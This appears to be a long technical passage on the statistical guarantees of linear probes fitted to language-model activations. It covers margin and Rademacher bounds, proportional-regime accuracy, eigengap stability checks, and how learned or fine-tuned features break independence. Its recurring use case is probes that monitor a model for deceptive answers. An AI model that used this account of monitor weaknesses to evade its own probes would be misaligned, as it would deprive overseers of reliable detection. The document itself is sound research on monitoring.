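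The engineer's logistic regression differs from the perceptron, but the two are related. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes a version of the perceptron that also updates on correct predictions whose score y(w·h) is below 1, and that shrinks w slightly at every step. This version minimises the average of max(1 − y(w·h), 0) plus the same penalty on ‖w‖² that the engineer uses. Without the shrinking, it makes at most (2 + R²)/γ² updates on separable data. The extra 2 hardly matters unless the activations have very small norms.

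A leave-one-out argument turns the limit on the perceptron's mistakes during fitting into a bound on true error. Suppose the perceptron runs repeatedly over n + 1 examples until it makes no more mistakes. If it never made a mistake on some example, fitting without that example would give the same final w, which labels it correctly. So if each example is left out in turn and the probe is refitted on the other n, the refitted probe can be wrong only on left-out examples that caused an update in the original run, and there are at most (R/γ)² of those. Each left-out example is as good as a fresh one for testing the probe fitted without it, so the expected true error of a probe fitted to n examples is at most the average of (R/γ)²/(n + 1) over random draws of n + 1 examples.

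This bound is 1% when R/γ = 10 and n = 10,000. The table compares it with the Rademacher bound for a separable sample, with δ = 0.05 in the Rademacher columns.

| n | Rademacher, R/γ = 10 | Rademacher, R/γ = 50 | Leave-one-out, R/γ = 10 | Leave-one-out, R/γ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1.06 | 5.06 | 0.25 | 6.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.21 | 1.01 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.021 | 0.10 | 0.0001 | 0.0025 |

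Each column holds the ratio fixed as the sample grows. In practice, adding points to a separable sample can shrink its margin but cannot increase it, so the bound will improve more slowly than the column shows.

The leave-one-out columns are also weaker than they look, because they bound an average over all the samples the engineer might have drawn. An average of 1% is compatible with an error of 20% on one sample in twenty. Vapnik and Chervonenkis stated a bound of this kind in 1974, and whether it could be turned into an equally tight guarantee for nearly every sample was an open problem until Hanneke and Kontorovich (2020), in *Stable Sample Compression Schemes*, solved it. They proved that if the sample is separable, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true error is at most a constant times

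((R/γ)² + ln(1/δ)) / n

for both the perceptron's final w and the hard-margin support vector machine, which picks the separating hyperplane with the largest margin. They did not work out the constant, so the formula shows how the error shrinks but gives no percentage.

Their proof relies on the fact that a support vector machine depends only on the points nearest to the hyperplane, so removing any of the others leaves it unchanged. The engineer's probe lacks this property because penalised logistic regression gives every example some influence on w. The Rademacher bound still covers her probe, since it holds for every w, regardless of how she found it.

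For bounds that hold for every w, Larsen and Schalburg have the best current rate. Let L be the share of training points with a margin of at most γ, and write ρ for R/γ. Leaving out the terms with δ, they show that the true error exceeds L by at most a constant times

√(L ρ² ln(e/L) / n) + ρ² ln(en/ρ²) / n.

When L = 0, only the second part remains, and the bound shrinks like 1/n (apart from the logarithm) instead of 1/√n. Grønlund and colleagues had already shown that the excess is this large for some distributions, so only the constant in the bound can be improved. At ρ = 10 and n = 10,000, the logarithm is 5.6. Hanneke and Kontorovich's result does not have this factor, but the two results are consistent because the first bound must hold for every hyperplane with margin γ, including the worst, whereas the support vector machine picks a particular one.

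If the data are not separable, the perceptron never stops making mistakes, but one can still bound the number it makes in a single pass. Mohri and Rostamizadeh assign a loss of max(1 − m/γ, 0) to each example on which the perceptron updates, where m is the example's signed distance from some reference hyperplane. The loss is 1 for a point on the hyperplane and 2 for a point at distance γ on the wrong side. If the losses sum to S, the perceptron makes at most (R/γ + √S)² mistakes. With R/γ = 10 and S = 25, that is at most 225 mistakes, or 2.25% of 10,000 examples. However, converting this to a bound on true error adds 6√(ln(2(n + 1)/δ)/n), which is 0.22 at this sample size and makes up nearly all of the resulting bound.

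Hanneke and Kontorovich show that, for separable data, no algorithm can guarantee an expected error that shrinks faster than a constant times min{d, (R/γ)²}/n. With d = 4,096, the two terms in the minimum are equal when R/γ = 64. Leaving constants aside, a probe on a model of this size benefits from its margin if R/γ is well below 64. Above 64, the dimension is the smaller term, and the probe again needs many thousands of examples in the worst case.

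### Random labels have thin margins

The margin is more informative than separability alone. The clearest example is a set of n mutually orthogonal activations, each with norm R.

When n activations hᵢ are orthogonal with norm R and their labels yᵢ = ±1 are chosen by coin toss, the probe w = Σ yᵢhᵢ gives each example the score w·hᵢ = yᵢR², so it classifies every example correctly. The length of w is R√n, so every point lies at a distance of R²/(R√n) = R/√n from the hyperplane w·h = 0. No hyperplane through the origin has a larger margin, because the squared distances of the n points from it add up to at most R².

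So the ratio R/γ is exactly √n. The second term of the Rademacher bound is then 2√n/√n = 2 whatever the sample size, and the perceptron bound is n mistakes on n examples. Both bounds are vacuous, as they should be for random labels. If the engineer's 400 activations were orthogonal, random labels would give a ratio of 20. A ratio of 5 would mean that her labels had a margin four times as large, relative to R, as random labels would, and the leave-one-out bound would then be 25/401, or 6%. The main thing margin theory adds is a useful bound in cases like this, where 400 examples in 4,096 dimensions are too few for a bound based on the parameter count.

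Margins, like separability, need more care when one label is rare. If 20 of 4,000 orthogonal activations are labelled positive at random, and the hyperplane need not pass through the origin, the largest margin is about R/9, compared with R/63 for balanced random labels. If new activations are orthogonal to these 4,000, the probe labels them all negative and misses every positive case. Its true error is still only 0.5%, because only 0.5% of cases are positive, so no correct bound on the overall error can reveal the problem. Someone monitoring for rare events therefore needs separate error bounds for positive and negative examples.

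### Centring, standardising and very large entries

Multiplying all activations by 10 multiplies both R and γ by 10, so their ratio is unchanged. Other simple transformations can change the ratio by a factor of ten or more, even when they don't affect which samples are separable.

Centring means subtracting the mean activation from every activation. This shifts all the points together, so a hyperplane shifted with them keeps the same margin, but R may become much smaller. Suppose each activation is the sum of a shared vector of length 100 and a perpendicular vector of length 10, and the margin is 1. R/γ is about 100 before centring and 10 afterwards. The required sample size grows with the square of this ratio, so centring reduces the sample size by a factor of about 100.

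A single very large entry, such as the values of about 8,000 in one Qwen model, can similarly loosen the bound. If the entry is the same for every example, centring removes it. If it varies between examples but is unrelated to the label, a probe can give it a weight of zero, so that it affects R but not the margin. If the remaining entries have a combined length of 100 and the margin is 5, R/γ is 20 without the large entry and 1,600 with it. To bring the second term of the Rademacher bound down to 0.1, the engineer would need 160,000 examples without the entry and about a billion with it, though the probe and its true error are identical. She should drop the entry, or at least rescale it.

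Huge entries loosen the bound less if they occur in only a few activations. The derivation of the Rademacher bound uses R, the largest norm, only to limit the average squared norm, so the square root of that average can replace R. If one activation in 10,000 had 80 times the norm of the rest, it would raise this square root by 28% but multiply the largest norm by 80.

Standardising centres each entry and then divides it by its standard deviation. The average squared norm of the result is exactly d, so R in this averaged sense is √4,096 = 64 and again depends on the dimension. Standardising can lower or raise R/γ, depending on whether the concept is in entries that vary less or more than the others. Suppose a single entry equals the label, +1 or −1, and the other 4,095 entries are noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 5, standardising lowers R/γ from 320 to 64. If the noise has a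 standard deviation of 0.1, standardising raises the ratio from about 6.5 to 64, because it inflates thousands of small entries. The ratio after standardising is lower when the concept is spread over many entries. If 100 standardised entries all equal the label, the margin is 10 and the ratio is 6.4.

The theorem holds as stated only if the engineer fixes any such transformation before she looks at her labelled sample. She can do this easily by computing means and standard deviations from other, unlabelled text.

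The ratio depends on the model, the layer, the kind of text and the preprocessing, so she has to measure it for her own data. Even a measured margin gives only a bound on the error, not an estimate of it, and may rank classifiers incorrectly. Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2023) tested this in *Input margins can predict generalization too*, using 550 trained image classifiers from a 2020 competition, in groups that each shared a dataset. Within each group, they ranked the networks by the training images' average distance from the decision boundary and compared the ranking with test accuracy. For most groups, the distance measured on the raw images did not predict accuracy.

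Mouton and colleagues argue that the nearest boundary often lies in a direction in which real images never vary, such as the colour of pixels that are black in every picture. When they measured the distance to the boundary only along the few directions with the most variance (three to eight, depending on the dataset), it predicted accuracy well and generally did better than other margin measures. These results do not apply directly to a linear probe, because whole networks have curved boundaries. But the explanation resembles the case of the very large entry, where R includes variation unrelated to the label.

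### Fresh examples

With 1,000 held-out examples, the added term is 0.039 at 95% confidence, whatever the margin. The engineer would need about 300,000 training examples at R/γ = 10, and nearly 7 million at R/γ = 50, for the Rademacher bound to come within 0.039 of the training error.

Hoeffding's inequality understates the advantage of testing on held-out examples when a probe makes few mistakes, because it allows for the most variable case, an error rate near one half. The exact binomial distribution gives a tighter bound. If the probe makes 10 mistakes on 1,000 held-out examples, its true error is at most 1.7% with 95% confidence, compared with 4.9% from Hoeffding's inequality. If it makes none, the exact limit is 0.3%.

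This also works for small datasets. The engineer can fit the probe to 150 of her 200 facts and hold out both versions of the other 50. She should count each fact as a single draw, because its two versions are dependent. If the probe labels all 100 held-out vectors correctly, then with 95% confidence it makes a mistake on at most 5.8% of facts of this kind. The Rademacher bound for the 300 training vectors would be vacuous at a ratio of 10, even if the vectors were independent.

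One advantage of margin bounds over a held-out set is that they hold for all hyperplanes at once. If a researcher fits the probe with 50 different penalty strengths, or adjusts w by hand after studying its mistakes on the training data, the bound is as valid for the final version as for the first. But each time she uses held-out examples to choose between versions, she weakens the guarantee they provide. A single margin bound doesn't cover a choice between probes on different layers, because each layer has its own activations and its own R/γ.

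They also help with decisions that come before any test. The required sample grows with (R/γ)², so halving the ratio is worth as much as four times the labels. That is a reason to centre the activations, to remove huge entries that carry no information about the label, and to penalise long weight vectors. (For a fixed gap between the scores of the two classes, a shorter w means a wider margin.)

The engineer can also use the margin to test whether her labels are related to the activations, without setting aside any data. She computes the largest separating margin for the real labels, then recomputes it, say, 99 times, each time choosing at random whether to swap the two labels in each pair. If the labels were unrelated to the activations, the real margin would have a 1% chance of being the largest of the 100. A real margin larger than all the others is good evidence of a signal, even at a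 sample size where every labelling is separable. The test doesn't give an error rate, so she still needs the 50 facts for that.

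## Probes fitted with fewer examples than dimensions

A bound on the true error has to hold for even the least favourable distribution, so most bounds are vacuous with 400 examples in 4,096 dimensions. Another kind of theory assumes a particular distribution and calculates the accuracy a probe will reach on it. The calculation lets the number of examples n and the dimension d grow together at a fixed ratio, which statisticians call the proportional regime. In this limit, quantities that vary from sample to sample, such as the fitted probe's accuracy, settle at fixed values. The limit is a good guide even at modest sizes. Montanari, Ruan and colleagues (2019) found in *The generalization error of max-margin linear classifiers* that their formulas matched simulations with n and d of only a few hundred.

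### How long a sample stays separable

Unpenalised logistic regression has no finite solution on a separable sample. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The phase transition for the existence of the maximum likelihood estimate*, show that a finite solution exists if and only if every hyperplane leaves at least one example strictly on the wrong side. Fitting software still returns an answer on separable data because it stops after a limited number of steps. Montanari and colleagues cite an earlier proof that, during gradient descent without a penalty, w grows without limit while its direction approaches that of the hard-margin support vector machine, the hyperplane with the largest margin.

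For coin-toss labels, Cover's formula puts the end of separability at n = 2d. Candès and Sur worked out where it lies when the labels depend on the activations. They assume Gaussian activations and a label whose log-odds are a linear function of the activation. Write s for the standard deviation of those log-odds. At s = 0 the label is a coin toss, and at large s the activation almost determines it. With balanced labels, a large sample is almost certainly separable if d/n is above

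min over t of E[max(tV − Z, 0)²]

and almost certainly not separable if d/n is below it. Here Z is a standard normal variable, and V is the activation's position along the true direction, scaled to variance 1 and multiplied by the label (+1 or −1). At s = 0, V is symmetric around zero, so t = 0 is the best choice and the formula gives 1/2, in agreement with Cover. At s = 4 it gives about 0.22, so a sample in 4,096 dimensions stays separable up to about 18,500 examples instead of 8,192. As s grows further, the threshold falls towards 0, because the true direction alone then separates nearly everything.

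At s = 4, even a probe that points exactly along the true direction mislabels 13% of new examples, because labels near the boundary are partly random. The engineer's probe could therefore separate 18,000 training examples perfectly and still mislabel at least 13% of new ones. Separating a sample several times larger than d is good evidence against coin-toss labels, but not evidence of a small error.

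Data with unbalanced labels also stay separable at larger sample sizes. If 90% of the labels are the same and the activations carry no signal, the threshold for d/n is 0.255, which corresponds to about 16,000 examples in 4,096 dimensions. In simulations by Candès and Sur with 4,000 examples, a finite solution existed in every run with d/n below 0.24 and in no run with d/n above 0.28.

Like separability itself, the threshold does not depend on how the variance is spread over the directions. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extends the result from Gaussian activations to elliptical distributions, some of which have heavier tails. Statisticians can correct an unpenalised fit for the effects of high dimension, but *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2023) notes that these corrections don't apply where no finite solution exists.

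Montanari and colleagues also calculated the test error of the largest-margin hyperplane on separable samples. When activations vary equally in every direction, the error falls as n grows, but so does the margin. Someone who judged the probe by its margin would wrongly conclude that extra examples had made it worse. The worst-case margin bound they tried stays above 1 throughout.

### Signal and noise in a fitted direction

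Gao and colleagues analyse RAPTOR, which is the kind of probe the engineer fits, with a penalty on ‖w‖² known as a ridge penalty. In their theoretical analysis, they assume that activations are Gaussian and vary equally in every direction, and that labels follow the same logistic rule as in Candès and Sur's model.

The analysis splits the fitted w into a part of length α along the true direction and a perpendicular part of length σ, which comes from accidents of the sample. With activations scaled to variance 1 in each direction, a new activation gets the score αZ + σW, where Z is its position along the true direction and W is independent noise, both standard normal. Only the ratio α/σ affects which side of zero the score falls on. The accuracy is

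E[p(Z) Φ(Zα/σ) + (1 − p(Z)) (1 − Φ(Zα/σ))].

Here p(Z) = 1/(1 + exp(−sZ)) is the probability that the label is positive, and Φ, the normal distribution function, gives the probability that the probe predicts a positive label.

The same ratio determines how stable the probe's direction is. If the engineer fits one probe to each of two independent samples, the probes' parts along the true direction agree, but their perpendicular parts are unrelated and so, in thousands of dimensions, almost at right angles. The cosine similarity of the two probes is therefore about α²/(α² + σ²).

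In general, α and σ come from three simultaneous equations that involve n/d, λ and s and have to be solved by computer. When the penalty is very strong, a short calculation is enough. The vector w then stays so close to zero that all examples have equal weight, and it points along the sum of all yᵢhᵢ. For s = 4, each term of the sum contributes 0.73 on average along the true direction, for a total of 0.73n. In the other directions, the terms are random vectors of length about √d, and their sum has a length of about √(nd). Hence α/σ = 0.73√(n/d). With d = 4,096, this gives the following values.

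| Examples n | n/d | α/σ | Accuracy | Cosine of two independent probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.1 | 0.23 | 57% | 0.05 |
| 4,096 | 1 | 0.73 | 68% | 0.35 |
| 16,384 | 4 | 1.46 | 77% | 0.68 |
| 40,960 | 10 | 2.31 | 82% | 0.84 |

No probe can exceed 87% accuracy in this example. Changing λ would hardly help with 400 examples, but it matters with more, and Gao and colleagues note that accuracy is not monotonic in λ. At 18,500 examples, where the sample stops being separable, a moderate penalty does better than an extremely strong penalty or none, both of which give an α/σ of about 1.55 and an accuracy of 78%.

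The 57% is too low for real activations, because the model gives the concept's direction no more variance than the other 4,095. If the standard deviation along that direction were ten times that along any other, the same 400 examples would give an accuracy of 87%, the highest a probe can reach here. Real activations have most of their variance in relatively few directions, so the engineer's accuracy depends heavily on whether her concept lies in one of them, and not only on the ratio n/d.

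### Comparison with real activations

Gao and colleagues tested whether the main trend in their Gaussian model also holds for real activations, though they do not claim that the model describes those activations exactly. They used two language models (Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B), three datasets and two layers, giving 12 settings. In each setting they fitted probes to six different fractions of the training data and compared the predicted accuracy with the accuracy on held-out examples.

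Gao and colleagues based the prediction on an auxiliary classifier, trained to stand in for the true direction, rather than on the three equations. They measured how much of each probe's score followed that classifier and how much was left over, and put the ratio of the two into the accuracy formula. Across the 12 settings, the median Spearman correlation between predicted and measured accuracy, which compares only their rankings, was 0.86. The median Pearson correlation, which measures how close the relation is to a straight line, was 0.90. For each setting, they report the penalty strength with the highest Spearman correlation, and these ranged from 1/3 to 100,000.

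These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. Accuracy nearly always rises with more examples, so a prediction that only ranked the six samples by size would also do well. Both correlations ignore constant errors, so a formula that was always 20 points too low could still have a correlation of 1. Picking the best penalty for each setting inflates the figures further.

Gao and colleagues also conclude that accuracy depends largely on n/d rather than on n itself. But their experiment can't separate the two effects, because d was the same for all six samples in a setting, so n and n/d rose together. A better test would also vary d, for example by projecting the activations to half as many dimensions. The experiment does support the weaker claim that a probe tends to be more accurate when more of its score follows the stand-in for the true direction, even though the activations are not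 Gaussian.

There is more direct evidence that real samples are separable, or nearly so. Gao and colleagues searched for an error-free hyperplane on the training data at each of 28 layers for six datasets, and found one in 152 of the 168 cases. The true number may be higher because the solver did not always converge. Separation alone is weak evidence of what the model represents, but it shows that an engineer will often have many error-free hyperplanes to choose from. The penalty helps determine which one she gets, or whether she gets one that makes a few training errors.

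Tuning the penalty strength λ improves accuracy. Across six models and six datasets, tuned probes beat probes with a fixed λ of 1/n by an average of 3.08 percentage points at the best layer and 3.52 points over all layers. The best-layer gain averaged about 6 points on HateXplain, a hate-speech dataset, where tuned probes reached 74% to 79%. On Cities, a dataset of statements about cities, both kinds of probe were at least 98.8% accurate and tuning made practically no difference. These results would roughly fit with some labels being noisy or ambiguous, since a stronger penalty keeps the probe from fitting those examples too closely.

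Tuning the penalty also made the direction of w more stable. Gao and colleagues repeatedly dropped a random 20% of the training data, refitted the probe and compared the resulting directions. The typical cosine similarity, averaged over layers, was 0.90 for tuned probes and 0.81 for those with a fixed penalty.

However, two such refits share about 80% of their examples, and therefore much of their noise. In the strong-penalty calculation with 400 examples, two overlapping samples would give a cosine of 0.81, while independent samples would give 0.05. The engineer can find out how much her probe's direction would change with a fresh set of labels by fitting one probe to each half of her data and comparing the two directions.

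A probe's direction can be stable without being accurate. In the Gaussian model, a larger α/σ improves both stability and accuracy. On real activations, Gao and colleagues also tested a simpler probe whose w is the difference between the average positive and the average negative activation. Its direction was the most stable of all, with a typical cosine of 0.99, but its accuracy at the best layer was 3.96 points below RAPTOR's. A likely reason is that the averages stabilise quickly, but their difference ignores correlations between the entries of an activation, so the resulting direction can be stable but suboptimal.

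### Checking stability with an eigengap

Huang (2025), in *Spectral Identifiability for Interpretable Probe Geometry*, proposes a check that an engineer could run before trusting a probe. It uses the matrix Γ = E[hhᵀ], where h is an activation vector. Each eigenvector of Γ is a direction in activation space, and its eigenvalue is the mean squared size of the activations along that direction. The probe uses only the k directions with the largest eigenvalues, and the eigengap is the difference between the kth largest eigenvalue and the next one. The engineer estimates Γ from a sample. The size of the estimation error, Δ, is the most that the difference between the estimate and Γ can stretch a unit vector.

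Under Huang's Spectral Identifiability Principle, the probe is stable if the estimation error Δ is smaller than the eigengap. When two eigenvalues are close together, a small error can swap their directions, and the probe then uses the wrong one. Huang's theorem bounds the sine of the angle through which the k-dimensional subspace turns by Δ/gap, so a large gap allows only a small turn. A small turn changes few predictions as long as few activations lie close to the decision boundary. For activations of bounded length, Δ shrinks roughly like √(log d / n), so the number of examples n must be at least on the order of log d / gap².

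The inequality as stated is wrong by a factor of up to 2. Suppose Γ has eigenvalues 2 and 1 along two axes, and the estimate has 1.4 and 1.6 along the same axes. The error Δ is 0.6 and the gap is 1, so the check passes with k = 1, even though the estimate's top direction is 90 degrees from the true one. The inequality holds with 2Δ/gap in place of Δ/gap, so the engineer should require Δ to be less than half the gap.

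A more serious problem is that Γ contains no labels, so relabelling the engineer's 400 vectors at random would change neither Γ nor the result of the check. This contradicts Huang's argument that Γ captures how the activations align with the label. Suppose one entry of every activation is around 8,000, as can happen in a Qwen model. That entry dominates Γ, the gap after the first eigenvalue is very large, and the check passes easily with k = 1. But if the entry is unrelated to deception, a probe restricted to that direction does no better than chance.

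This does not contradict the theorem, which only limits how often the probe disagrees with the best probe in the true subspace, because two probes can agree perfectly and both be useless. The check is more informative when the concept dominates the activations. If deceptive examples cluster around a vector μ and honest ones around −μ, and μ is long compared with the other variation, then the top eigenvector points along μ.

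The theorem also leaves out the error from fitting the probe's weights. It covers a probe that estimates the subspace from the sample but uses the weights that are optimal for the whole distribution. The engineer does not know those weights, so she has to fit k weights to her labels. With k = 10, this is far easier than fitting 4,097 numbers, but it still adds error.

Huang tested the principle only on simulated data, using 100 to 1,000 draws from Gaussian and heavy-tailed distributions for which Γ is known exactly. The angle stayed below Δ/gap, and the risk of misclassification rose sharply when the sample fell below about 500. That threshold is specific to the simulated distributions, and Huang leaves tests on real networks to future work.

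For real activations, Huang suggests splitting the sample in two, estimating Γ on each half and taking half the size of the difference as an estimate of Δ. This needs no labels, so the engineer can use as much unlabelled text as she likes, not just her 400 labelled examples. If she plans to reduce her activations to a few principal directions before fitting, this is an easy way to check whether those directions are stable, though she still needs labelled examples to check whether they contain her concept.

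## What the bounds assume when the features are learned

The bounds so far treat activations as given points, but a language model computes them with a feature map learned from text. The VC and margin bounds still apply if the model is frozen and the engineer's labelled sample was not used to train it. If the sample was used, the bounds on the probe's error can be small even when the probe does no better than random guessing on new text.

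### Why frozen features cause no difficulty

Write φ for the feature map, so that φ(x) is the activation for a text x. Suppose the engineer's labelled texts (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) are i.i.d. draws from a distribution D, and that they are independent of φ. Then any classical bound holds for a probe fitted to their activations:

1. Suppose we know φ completely. Because the sample is independent of φ, this tells us nothing about the sample, and the n examples are still independent draws from D.
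2. The same function φ turns every text into an activation, so the pairs (φ(xᵢ), yᵢ) are independent draws from a single distribution over labelled vectors.
3. The classical bound holds for every such distribution. Given φ, it therefore fails with probability at most δ.
4. This is true of every φ, so averaging over all the feature maps that training might have produced still gives a probability of at most δ.

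The bound holds however φ was learned, provided φ does not depend on the particular examples the engineer drew. The model's 8 billion parameters do not enter the bound, because she fits only 4,097 numbers. The feature map may depend on D, so the model can have been trained on millions of conversations like hers, and this may even help her by widening the margin between the two classes. The guarantee covers only the φ she used, so it does not carry over to an updated model.

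### A feature map that stores the labels

Suppose that the engineer has labelled each of 400 texts by coin toss, and that the feature map has stored those labels. If x is one of her texts, the first entry of φ(x) is its label, +1 or −1. For any other text, the first entry is 0. All other entries are 0 for every text.

A probe that uses only the first entry separates the sample perfectly. Every activation in the sample has norm 1 and lies at distance 1 from the hyperplane, so R/γ = 1, the best possible value. For 400 examples, the Rademacher bound on the true error is 0 + 0.10 + 0.06 = 16%, and the leave-one-out bound is 0.25%. But every new text has the activation 0, so the probe gives them all the same label and mislabels about half.

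This is the textbook's memorising predictor, with the sample stored in the feature map instead of in the classifier. The proof fails at step 1 because this φ determines the sample, so given φ the examples are not random.

Neural networks can come close to this without anyone designing them to. In *Measuring Generalization with Optimal Transport*, Chuang, Mroueh and colleagues (2021) trained two image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, one with the correct labels and the other with random ones. Both reached 100% accuracy on the training pictures. On new pictures, the network trained on correct labels had an error of 12.9%, and the other had an error of 89.7%, about the 90% expected from guessing. When they computed margins from features inside each network, the ordinary margins hardly distinguished the two.

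A held-out set reveals the problem, provided that the set had no influence on φ either. If the feature map has also stored the held-out labels, the probe will score 100% on them.

### How independence fails in practice

Fine-tuning the model on the probe's own labels is the most direct way to break independence. In *Beyond External Monitors*, Chen, Shao and colleagues (2026) propose TELLME, a fine-tuning method meant to make models easier to monitor. It uses examples that people have sorted by behaviour, such as safe and harmful answers. A contrastive loss trains the model to give similar activations to examples of the same behaviour and dissimilar activations to examples of different behaviours. Chen and colleagues explain the benefit with Chuang and colleagues' margin bound, whose first term is the share of labelled examples with a small margin. They apply the bound to the examples they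 used for fine-tuning, but it requires a feature map that is independent of those examples.

One could try to repair the argument by treating the fine-tuned map as one of a finite list of possible maps and proving a bound that holds for all of them. TELLME adjusts 41.9 million parameters. At 16 bits each, the natural logarithm of the list's length is about 465 million, and with the 16,000 examples in the safe-or-harmful task, the added term is about 120. The bound would drop below 1 only with hundreds of millions of examples.

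Fresh test data give a usable guarantee without these assumptions. Fine-tuning raised the probes' test accuracy in all nine combinations of model and task, by 5.6 percentage points on average. On Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy at telling safe answers from harmful ones rose from 82.9% to 84.6%, measured on 2,000 test examples. If those examples are independent and nobody used them to choose anything, the true error of the probe on the fine-tuned model is at most 18.1% with 95% confidence, whatever the fine-tuning did to the training examples.

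Pretraining is a subtler problem, because it can break independence even if the model was trained on the engineer's texts without her labels. For example, a feature map could compute the correct label for every text in its training corpus and return 0 for all others. If her texts were in that corpus, a probe on these features would be perfect on her sample and useless on new text. A milder version is plausible, since a model may represent a famous fact more clearly than an obscure one. The engineer's prompts are probably not in any corpus, but the fact about the blue whale surely is. Holding out some of her facts does not help if the model was trained on those as well. It would be safer to test on texts written after the developer finished collecting the training data. This matters more for a public dataset, because the corpus may contain the labels next to the texts.

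The engineer can also make her features depend on the test set by using test scores to choose them. The correction for picking the best of 128 probes also works for longer lists. With 32 layers, two token positions and five penalty strengths, there are 320 probes, and the 95% term for 1,000 test examples rises from 0.039 for a single probe to 0.066. Even a million probes would raise it only to 0.092. But this works only if she draws up the list before looking at any test scores. If she tests ten probes and designs each one after seeing the earlier scores, the list has to include every probe she might have designed. With scores rounded to whole percentages, nine earlier scores can take up to 101⁹ combinations, and the term rises to 0.15. This is a worst case, but it is a good reason to keep some test examples unused until the end.

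If a researcher instead uses the training sample to choose the layer and token position, a margin bound still holds once she splits the failure probability δ among the 64 candidate feature maps.

Independence can fail within the sample, too. Say the engineer labels 200 documents of 500 tokens each and treats them as 100,000 examples. Hoeffding's inequality would then add only 0.004 to the held-out error. But tokens from one document share a topic, an author and usually a label, so a probe that misclassifies one will often misclassify the others. If the errors on any two tokens in a document have a correlation of 0.1, the average error over all 100,000 tokens varies about as much as an average over 2,000 independent ones.

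For a valid guarantee, she can compute the share of mislabelled tokens in each document. These 200 shares are independent and lie between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality applies and gives a term of 0.087. Tokens drawn at random from the 200 documents would also be independent draws, but the guarantee would cover only those documents. She should also keep each document entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. Otherwise, the probe could score well by recognising documents.

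Suppose the engineer asks the monitored model to label which of its own answers were deceptive. Once the model is frozen, its verdict is a function of the text (plus some independent randomness if it samples its answers), so the labelled examples are still i.i.d. and every bound holds. But the bound now limits how often the probe disagrees with the model's verdicts, not how often it is wrong about deception. If the probe disagrees with the verdicts on at most 3% of answers and the verdicts are wrong on 10%, the probe may be wrong on up to 13%. Low disagreement may also be weak evidence that the probe detects deception, since the activations may contain the model's verdict in a form that is easy to read.

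### Theorems about learned features

The argument for frozen features does not explain why features a model learned for one purpose should suit another. Some theorems address this by covering how both the feature map and the probe are learned.

In multi-task representation learning, a system learns one feature map from many labelled tasks and reuses it for a new task. Suppose an ideal map φ* has k entries, and the target in every task t is a linear function wₜ·φ*(x). Training produces a different map. The best linear regression from the learned features to φ*(x) leaves an error in each of the k entries. Let Λ be the matrix of average pairwise products of these errors. The best linear predictor on the learned features for a task with weights w then has mean squared error wᵀΛw.

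Now let C be the average of wₜwₜᵀ over the training tasks and ν its smallest eigenvalue. The average error on the training tasks is the trace of ΛC, which is at least ν times the trace of Λ. For a new task with a w of length 1, the error is at most the trace of Λ. Hence

error on the new task ≤ (average error on the training tasks) / ν.

The task-diversity condition is that ν is not zero or very small. If the training tasks never use some direction of φ*, then ν = 0, the learned map can drop that direction without increasing the training error, and a new task that depends on it may fail. When the wₜ have length 1, ν is at most 1/k. With k = 100 and perfectly diverse tasks, an average training error of 0.0001 therefore guarantees an error of at most 0.01 on the new task. This guarantee is for the best probe on the learned features, and the engineer still has to use her labels to find a good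 one. A complete theorem also needs a term for the error from learning the map with limited data.

Next-token prediction is a little like this, because the last layer of a language model has a separate weight vector for each token in the vocabulary and applies all of them to the same activation. There are far more tokens than dimensions, so the vectors may well cover every direction, though ν could still be tiny. Deception must also be a linear function of the same ideal features, which is a harder condition to meet and one that next-token prediction doesn't guarantee. The result would also concern the activations that go into the output layer, whereas deception probes usually work best in the middle of the model.

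Contrastive pretraining allows a similar argument without labels. Suppose every text belongs to a hidden class. Training draws two texts x and x⁺ independently from one class, and a third text x⁻ from a class chosen afresh. The loss is

ℓ(φ(x)·(φ(x⁺) − φ(x⁻))), with ℓ(v) = log₂(1 + e⁻ᵛ).

Because ℓ is convex, replacing φ(x⁺) and φ(x⁻) by the averages of their classes can only lower the expected loss. What remains is the loss of a linear probe whose w is the difference between two class averages. The exception is when both classes happen to be the same, which has some probability τ and gives a loss of exactly 1. Therefore

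average probe loss ≤ (contrastive loss − τ) / (1 − τ).

A probe's loss is at least 1 on any text it mislabels, so bounding the loss also bounds the error rate. With ten equally common classes, τ is 0.1, so a contrastive loss of 0.19 guarantees an average error of at most 10%.

The average is over all pairs of classes, so the probe for one pair can be much worse than the average. The concept must also be one of the hidden classes, and x and x⁺ must have nothing in common beyond their class. Ordinary language models do not meet these conditions, because next-token training does not draw such pairs. TELLME comes closer because human labels define its classes, although its loss has a somewhat different form. The inequality uses the expected loss over the whole distribution, which can be much higher than the loss on the fine-tuning examples. To measure the expected loss, the engineer would need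 fresh labelled texts, which she could use to test the probe directly.

The margin bound that Chen and colleagues use is different again. For a probe whose w has length 1, it takes the form

true error ≤ share of training points with margin below γ + V/γ + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

V measures how spread out the activations are within each class. For each class, we draw two independent sets of activations, each as large as the training sample for that class, and pair them up so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible. V is the expected value of this minimum average distance, averaged over the classes. The proof uses the same loss function as the Rademacher bound. This loss changes by at most 1/γ per unit of distance, so its averages over the two sets differ by at most 1/γ times the average distance within pairs.

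If each class lies within a ball of radius r, no two activations in a class are more than 2r apart, so V is at most 2r. With γ = 20r, the middle term is then at most 0.1 for any number of examples. Without such clusters, V may shrink extremely slowly as n grows. Chuang and colleagues show that in d dimensions it falls at least as fast as n to the power −1/d, up to a constant. At that rate, halving V would take 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ times as many examples in 4,096 dimensions, or 1,024 times as many if the activations lay close to a 10-dimensional set. The middle term of the Rademacher bound halves with four times as many examples in any dimension, because its proof uses the probe's linearity. For a linear probe, the bound with V is therefore mainly of interest when the classes form tight clusters.

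Chuang and colleagues state the theorem for a fixed feature map, so it does not cover the learning of the features. Their lemma on estimating V from data, which they describe as a kind of generalisation error for the encoder, also takes the map as given. Chen and colleagues report that an estimate of V for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.00073 to 0.00025 after fine-tuning with TELLME. This lowers V/γ unless γ shrinks by the same factor or more. The estimate has to come from texts that the fine-tuning did not use, since TELLME's loss directly rewards tight clusters on the texts it did use.

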